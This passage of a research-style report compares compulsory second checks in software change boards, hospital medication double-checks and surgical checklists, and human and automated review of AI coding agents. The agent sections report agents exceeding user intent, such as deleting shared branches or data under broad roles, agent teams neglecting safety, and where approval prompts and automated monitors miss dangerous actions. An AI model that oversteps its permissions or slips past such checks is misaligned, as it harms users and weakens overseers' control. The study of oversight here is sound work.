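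Defenders of approval boards can reasonably reply that organisations with riskier systems or worse records are more likely to adopt boards. DORA partly agrees, noting that organisations often add approvals after problems with their releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of changes would fail in troubled organisations and 15% in the rest. If the troubled organisations set up boards that prevent a quarter of their failures, both groups end up at 15%. A survey would find no difference, even though the boards worked. DORA nevertheless concludes that adding approvals after problems "will make things worse", which is more than a single survey can establish.

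Records from British finance avoid the problem of self-reported failures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's regulator, analysed over a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that in some firms the board had never rejected one.

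A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because engineers who expect questions may prepare more carefully or withdraw weak proposals. But the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes still caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA attributed the gap to the complexity of major changes, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without boards.

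Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused incidents, although companies usually rush them through with less scrutiny. The FCA suggested two possible explanations: people may be more alert in an emergency, or an incident may already be open, in which case a failed change would not necessarily add to the count. The low rate therefore does not necessarily show that scrutiny is unnecessary.

The review also contains evidence for formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. But firms that released changes more often also had higher success rates, which is closer to DORA's view. Forrester's *The New Change Management* may reconcile the two. It reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not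 associated with availability or failure rates. These are all correlations, and well-run firms could have both good governance and few incidents for other reasons.

In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA now recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to back up the review and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. No trial has compared this arrangement with an approval board. Part of the support for it is Bacchelli and Bird's finding that reviewers who know the files give deeper and more useful comments. That finding suggests that the senior sign-off Amazon reportedly planned in March 2026 would help most if the senior engineers worked on the systems being changed. If they were approving requests from teams whose code they seldom read, their role would be much like a board's.

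## Compulsory second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, a form of added review that hospitals have used for decades. Researchers have watched nurses do these checks and have planted errors to see how many the nurses find.

Some of these rules were probably introduced after incidents. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) compared the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, which run public hospitals. All 82 required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, but they differed a good deal on what else needed one. Halligan and colleagues suspect that the lists grew in response to local mistakes. For example, a trust might add fluids to its list after an error with intravenous fluid.

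### What two nurses do when the rule requires both

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded how the nurses gave 5,140 doses of medication to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' notes with the children's medical records.

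For most medicines, the hospital required an independent check, in which a second nurse verifies the order, the calculation and the prepared dose without hearing anything about them from the first. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence what they see, such as the drug's name.

| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
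| Doses that two nurses checked | 3,332 (94%) | 416 (26%) |
| Doses that two nurses checked independently | 36 (1%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, two nurses | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, one nurse or an incomplete check | 71 | 37 |

(The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Where the rule applied, about one dose in nine involved errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm.)

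Nurses nearly always signed for the second check but hardly ever did it the way the policy described, so a hospital that counted signatures would have overestimated compliance. The checks they did perform didn't seem to prevent errors either. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, a required second check was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 21% higher.

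A modest benefit is still possible. Only 231 of the doses that needed a full second check went without one, so the comparison group is small. The comparison would also understate any benefit if nurses skipped the check mainly when a dose looked simple.

Optional checks lowered the odds of an error by 29%, a statistically significant result. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for one, so perhaps a check works better when somebody has a real doubt. The evidence for this idea is thin, though it is attractive for agent tools. Nurses also asked for optional checks more often when they weren't handling several tasks at once, and adjustment may not fully remove the effect of being less busy. The difference between the 11% and 29% estimates could also be due to chance.

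Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time on average, and Westbrook, Li and colleagues estimated that the checks took up about 133 nurse-hours a day across the whole hospital.

### Whether the evidence is negative or just poor

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good, and one of those measured only whether nurses followed the rule. One of the other two, an observational study in Finland, linked double-checking to 56% lower odds of an error.

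The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When researchers planted a wrong dose, 33% of the pairs told to double-check found it, compared with 9% of those told to use a single check. With a wrong vial, the figures were 100% and 54%. Koyama and colleagues describe the study as showing no significant association, which understates the result, because the differences were large and the study was small. But the two groups also handled different drugs, and the double-checkers gave insulin, which nurses may treat more carefully whatever the rule.

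The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. That is fair, but that lack also weakens the institute's own case for using independent checks selectively.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. It estimated that single-checking would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so double-checking took about 20 extra hours for each recorded error it prevented (17 ÷ 0.86). The true figure was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports and must have missed many errors. Direct observation in Sydney found more than 200 times as many errors per dose. The drugs and definitions differed, but a gap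 that wide suggests that a company could miss many failures if it judges a mandate by the incidents its engineers choose to report.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose one checker misses 40% of faults. If a second checker is equally good and their misses are independent, the share that both miss (the escape rate for the pair) is

0.40 × 0.40 = 16%.

Independence here means that a fault the first checker missed is no harder than average for the second. That is often untrue even when the two never speak. Suppose 30% of faults are invisible to both, perhaps because the screen doesn't show the necessary information, and each checker finds six-sevenths of the rest. One checker alone still misses 0.30 + (0.70 × 1/7) = 40%, as before. But the share that both miss is now

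0.30 + (0.70 × 1/7 × 1/7) = 31%.

The second checker reduced the share of faults missed by 9 percentage points, compared with the 24 points expected if the two checkers' errors were independent. A third checker would reduce it by only about one more point, because nearly all the remaining faults are ones that no checker would catch.

In general, when two equally good checkers work separately, the share of faults that both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across faults. The variance measures how much faults differ in difficulty. If all faults are equally hard to spot, the variance is zero and the pair misses 16%. In the second example, the variance is about 0.154, and adding it to 0.16 gives the same 31%.

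Making hidden faults visible can therefore catch more faults than adding a person. If a better screen revealed half of the invisible faults, and a checker found six-sevenths of those too, one checker would miss 0.15 + (0.85 × 1/7) = 27% of faults, fewer than two people would miss with the old screen. The broad role behind the Cost Explorer disruption may have been an invisible fault, since a second engineer who saw only the proposed change could not have noticed it.

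Both checkers can also become less careful when they know about each other. If each missed 63% of faults instead of 40%, the pair would miss about 40% (0.63 × 0.63), the same share as one person checking alone.

### Checking independently under supervision

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, tested what happens when nurses do check independently. In a randomised simulation with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and gave medicines under both single-checking and independent double-checking. The last column of the table is a calculation of what two nurses would find if their misses were independent and each was as good at finding errors as the average nurse in that row.

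| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Overall, the second nurse provided about half of the improvement expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to the full improvement. Early-career nurses seemed to do slightly worse with a second check, although that drop could be due to chance. They found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

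The trial was a simulation in which the nurses could hardly skip the check. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), which calls for an end to mandatory double-checking, reports that most of the nurses thought independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. The rule would therefore probably work no better in a real hospital than it did in the trial.

### How one checker comes to depend on the other

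The most obvious reason a second check depends on the first is that the two checkers share information. One medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" The first question contains the answer, and people tend to see what they expect. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the wrong step together and did not notice the error. An engineer who reads a colleague's explanation of a change before the change itself is in a similar position.

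Clearer instructions don't seem to be enough to make nurses check independently. Among the English policies, 63% mentioned that the check had to be independent and only 26% explained how to do it or why it mattered. But the Sydney hospital had a detailed policy with a flow chart, and its nurses still checked independently only 1% of the time.

Deference is another cause, since a junior nurse may be reluctant to correct a senior one or may assume that the senior nurse must be right. The second nurse can also lead the first to drop a correct concern. In the simulation with 43 pairs, some second nurses reassured a colleague who was right to be worried, or hurried them along. In senior sign-off of the kind reported at Amazon, the more experienced person checks second. That should make it easier to object, but a junior engineer may also prepare less carefully, expecting the senior one to catch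 any mistake.

That belief is the third cause, and it can affect both people at once. The first person assumes that the second will catch any mistake, and the second assumes that a competent colleague has already looked. Repetition makes this worse, because a check that nurses do many times a day and that rarely finds anything becomes automatic. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

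### Dropping the rule

Westbrook cites a study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients, which suggests that the compulsory checks had not been preventing many errors. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) reports that a children's hospital in Michigan ran at least four projects to get nurses to follow its double-check procedure more often, then concluded that single checks were safer and more efficient.

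These reports are encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a failed mandate, but they have the same weaknesses as before-and-after reports of success.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian wards for newborn babies, offers some evidence that second checks help. Units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units where every drug was checked. But units with no second check were not significantly worse than those that checked every drug. If the checks explained the result, units without any should have done worst, so the result more likely reflects other differences between the wards or in how willingly they report mistakes.

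### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The best-known compulsory check in medicine is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and that the patient has had any antibiotics needed.

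*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. Governments and hospitals adopted it quickly, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one afterwards.

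| | Pilot study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario could be due to chance, but the checklist may still have had an effect there. Urbach and colleagues reject low statistical power as an explanation for their result because they studied more than 200,000 operations. That was enough to detect an effect as large as in the pilot, where deaths nearly halved, but not to rule out a smaller one. The results were consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise in the odds of dying. The estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which the study could not distinguish from no change.

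Another explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The province's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but they assessed their own compliance. Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted figures of that kind in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory fully completed it in 39% of operations. According to Urbach and colleagues, the odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist and did not fall among the rest.

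The effect in the Dutch result is so large that it is hard to believe it came entirely from doing the check properly. Teams are more likely to leave a list unfinished when a patient is dying on the table, so the danger probably caused some of the incomplete lists. A company that compared thoroughly reviewed changes with hurried ones would have the same problem if its engineers hurried mostly during emergencies.

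The pilot's results may also overstate the benefit. There was no control group, and staff who knew they were being studied may have taken more care. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not explain the improvement, though people who know they are being studied can be more careful even without one. Regression to the mean is less of a concern, because the organisers chose the hospitals to represent different regions rather than for poor results.

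The pilot's results for individual hospitals raise further doubts about how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures. At one hospital, teams already took all six for 94% of patients and did so no more often afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication or chance could explain that. At another, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. The checklist seems to have fixed a serious omission there, which hospitals in Ontario may not have had. In the pilot's richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, so Ontario had less reason to expect a large improvement than the headline figures suggested.

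Chance also made some hospitals look like successes. After adopting the checklist, six of Ontario's 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about two or three in each direction. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have appeared to work.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. Each pilot hospital had a local leader and its administration's support. Researchers told the leaders where care was falling short before introducing the checklist, then visited each site and helped to train staff. Ontario required no formal team training. Urbach and colleagues note that the later studies with effects as large as the pilot's either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks that ran from before surgery until the patient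 went home.

This supports careful implementation but doesn't show which part of it matters. Those studies were also observational, and 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some kind of special intervention or educational programme when they introduced the list, so adding a course to a compulsory check was not enough to reproduce the pilot's results. In training, teams may need to practise the check together, with someone watching whether they really do it.

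## People reviewing the work of AI agents

A company can have people check an AI agent's work before each action, before the release of a finished change, or later, on a sample of past work. Reviewers see different things at each point and can stop different failures.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Time available | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or edit, often with the agent's reason for it | Seconds, while the agent waits | A destructive command, before it runs |
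| Reading a finished change | All the altered code, usually with test results | Minutes or hours | Faulty code, before customers use it |
| Auditing a sample afterwards | A record of what the agent did and what came of it | As long as the auditor likes | The next failure of the same kind |

In the Cost Explorer case, an approval prompt could have stopped the deletion if the engineer had read it properly. Reviewing a finished change would have helped only if the agent had to submit its plan as code first, because an agent working directly on a live system can do the damage before a reviewer sees the change. Auditors of earlier sessions might have found that engineers were letting Kiro work under roles with broader permissions than they realised.

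Audits are better at finding repeated problems than one-off mistakes. Suppose auditors examine 5% of sessions and spot 60% of the problems in them. They have a 3% chance of catching a problem that occurs in a single session. If the same problem occurs in 20 sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits and agreed on a plan with the agent before it started, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result.

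### How people use approval prompts

For a long time, Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may often have wanted a different design rather than seen any danger, but they do seem to have read the plans.

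Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. If a company orders its engineers to approve every action, the order might have little effect unless the company also stops them from changing these settings.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's research on jc-aiwiki, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting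 it.

That could be a sensible use of attention when an agent is slowly doing a task the wrong way, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes one second. The change may also be weaker evidence of trust than it seems. Manual approval was the default, and some people were adjusting the product to their taste, as Anthropic notes in the text that The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about agents from the start.

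### How often people notice an agent's error

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that looks things up on the web. In the second and third studies, participants judged whether the agent's answers were right.

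| Experiment | Errors to notice | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command per tester | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Faults in code that passed its automated checks | 28 of 71 (39%), found and fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Wrong answers, with three different displays | 39%, 52% and 65% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Wrong answers, with an old and a new display | 13 of 24 (54%) with each |

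(The counts in the last row are not in the paper, but its published averages imply them.)

The first result comes from the setup closest to an approval mandate, and it is the most discouraging. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who approve quickly. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to a live database. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Engineers working on their own projects may well do better, but even if they did three times as well, they would still miss about six dangerous commands in ten.

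Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had much longer to look at the code. Each received two correct solutions, two with a visible failure and two with a silent fault, which the automated checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the silent fault, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Requiring reviewers to confirm on a form that they are satisfied would therefore have caught few of these failures. Dhanorkar found that some working developers similarly treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

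Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62% of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 43% on the others, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore reward those who miss more faults.

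Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. These results give some support for having senior engineers do the reviewing, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the advanced programmers still failed to fix 43% of the faults.

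After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. Every participant got the feedback, so the improvement could be due to practice, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and is worth testing.

Seeing the agent fail may also help by making reviewers more alert, though any effect seems to have lasted about one task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution had come between the visible failure and the silent fault. Those 11 tasks came from six people. Across the whole experiment, participants did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one.

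A better display doesn't necessarily help people catch more of an agent's errors. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people the agent's work as a flowchart, as a text with citations, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People recognised the most wrong answers with the checklist, but each display came with different questions, which may explain the difference. In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and balanced the questions. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. When they missed one, they were more confident in the wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

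In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. An engineer makes the same mistake by approving a change because the agent's account of it sounds sensible.

Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without looking for independent evidence automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues describe decades of research on other machines, which found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and lose practice at the work they may have to take over. This can cancel part of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 actions and its reviewers catch half, so five get through. A new version makes only five errors, but reviewers now trust it more and catch only one, so four get through. Failures fall by only a fifth even though the agent makes half as many errors.

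### When the number of changes doubles

Agents also produce more work to review. If the hours available for review stay fixed, the time for each change is

time per change = review hours ÷ number of changes,

so doubling the number of changes halves the time for each. A reviewer with ten hours a week and 40 changes can spend 15 minutes on each. With 80 changes, that falls to seven and a half minutes.

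*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. Average output among the 802 developers in the records rose from 21 changes a month to 44. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

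The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If the reviewer in the example used to have 15 minutes to read 35 lines and now has seven and a half minutes to read 61, the time per line would have dropped from about 26 seconds to about 7.

The company coped mainly by automating more of its reviews. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all changes, so their number grew as fast as the number of changes. A rule requiring human review of every change would have increased the number of human reviews by about 47% (100 ÷ 68 = 1.47) for people whose workload had already doubled.

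Reviewers at other organisations have kept up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. Throughout the period, people there reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people running many agents at once, the share of changes that people reviewed was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, and later fell below 30%.

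The share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise at the company that He and colleagues studied, despite the thinner review. A revert undoes an earlier change, so it captures only faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and found easiest to fix by withdrawing it. No revert appears in the records if an engineer repairs the fault with new code, if nobody has found the fault yet, or if an agent deletes live data without changing the code. Reverts also don't show severity, because withdrawing a misspelt label counts the same as withdrawing a change that took down the shop.

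The number of reverted changes can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady. The researchers estimated that, at April 2026 levels of usage, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. The average change was less likely to be reverted, but customers may still have encountered more faulty changes than before.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found none. For example, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they had no data on incidents and do not rule out slower harm. The revert rate may have stayed flat because human review had been catching few of these faults, because the automated reviewers made up for the loss, or because the agents improved enough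 to offset it.

How much human review a company needs also depends on whether it can tell which work is doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. The system that needed less review presumably gave better signs of when it was likely to be wrong.

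### Review by other AI systems

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check did much better than the human testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Adding the testers would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands that the check let through. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16.

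Those commands were obviously dangerous, but real ones are harder to classify. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them (margin of error roughly 9% to 30%). Employees had refused some of these actions when the agent proposed them, so people do sometimes catch them.

Evidence from actual use also favours the automated check, but less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

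AI systems can also review finished code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 past changes that had introduced security flaws into major projects such as Firefox. Without being told what was wrong, the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All 265 changes had passed whatever checks the projects used at the time, so the better models would have caught many flaws that those checks missed.

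Using several models helps less than these figures suggest. If the eight models made mistakes independently, the expected number of flaws missed by all of them would be 0.05 out of 265, calculated by multiplying their miss rates. Instead, all eight missed the same 23 flaws. Mistakes overlap even between models from different companies, and the same kind of dependence limits the benefit of having two nurses check one dose. In 68% of the misses, the model raised a concern about a file containing the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A human reviewer might follow up the concern and find the real fault, or might dismiss the explanation and move on.

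A model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree on the wrong answer if they come from the same developer. More accurate models also tend to agree more on their errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

A fresh review by the same model can still catch many errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 draft solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer model, which could not run the code, then read each draft and wrote the final version.

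| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work, it repaired 21 of its 33 failures, so it could catch some mistakes as a reviewer that it had missed as the author. Claude repaired slightly more of those failures, but the reviewed drafts were still no better than what Claude wrote alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke more correct programs than it fixed faulty ones. A company could avoid most of that damage by letting the reviewer comment without rewriting anything, but somebody would then have to judge the comments.

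Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested more directly whether a different reviewer helps, using 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. The evidence is also weak because Song could not confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

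Automated reviewers create extra work when they raise false or unimportant concerns. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole projects for bugs and compared their reports with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. The best setup found 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and no setup had more than 8.1% of its reports match one. Most of the other reports described real bugs that the maintainers had not chosen to fix.

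### When nobody owns the result

Companies also run agents in teams, where some agents can review others' work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible.

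A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team did. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers than for a single agent. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

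Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and able to change any file in it, worked better. Across the five models tested, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though the effect was uneven. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by about 32 points.

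The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on a second task, recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks measured how agents handled a trade-off more than whether they could find a hidden fault.

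This result about software agents strongly resembles what happens when two nurses each rely on the other, though it is only weak evidence about people. It suggests that a review mandate should name one person who is responsible for the whole change and can stop it, rather than just add another signature.

### What people can add

None of these results means companies should drop human review. The person who instructed the agent often knows something it does not. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the agent to compare ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium, it assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay different prices. Any user could have corrected the assumption from memory, but only two of the 12 noticed it.

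Anthropic's automated check was weakest at working out what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as permission. In one incident, an employee asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it deleted the copies on a shared server. A stranger reading the log can't be sure whether the employee wanted that, but the employee would know at once if the request to confirm said plainly what would be deleted.

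People can also be accountable in a way that software cannot. A named engineer can explain a decision afterwards, and may review the change more carefully knowing they might have to. But accountability helps only if the reviewer has enough time and authority. If an engineer has seven minutes to review an unfamiliar change and no real power to delay it, naming them mainly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

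Human review makes most sense for irreversible actions, because there are usually few of them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and an engineer has half an hour to check them. Checking every action would leave 1.8 seconds for each. If only five could destroy live data and the engineer checks just those, each gets six minutes, which is enough to look up what a command will delete and whether a backup exists. Anthropic has made the automated check the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

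An automated check can also select which actions people review. In its test, the earlier version of Anthropic's check stopped 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of dangerous ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, it would send about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones to a person, and the other two dangerous actions would go ahead unreviewed. Roughly one request in six would then be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if people had to approve everything. Reviewers who often find something are less likely to click "yes" out of habit, but no experiment has yet tested whether they would catch more dangerous actions.

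## Changing permissions and systems instead of people

A system change alters what a tool or its surroundings allow, so safety depends less on people being careful. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the engineer supervising it is tired. Safety specialists generally prefer such changes to training and extra checks, though there is less evidence for that preference than its popularity suggests.

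### The hierarchy of controls

The standard ranking of remedies in workplace safety is the hierarchy of controls from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something safer and then adding engineering controls, which put a barrier between people and the hazard. Administrative controls, such as training and written procedures, rank fourth, and personal protective equipment ranks last. A factory with a noisy machine could stop using it, buy a quieter one, enclose it, train staff to limit their time near it, or hand out earplugs. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026), the first three controls rank higher because they limit exposure without much human involvement.

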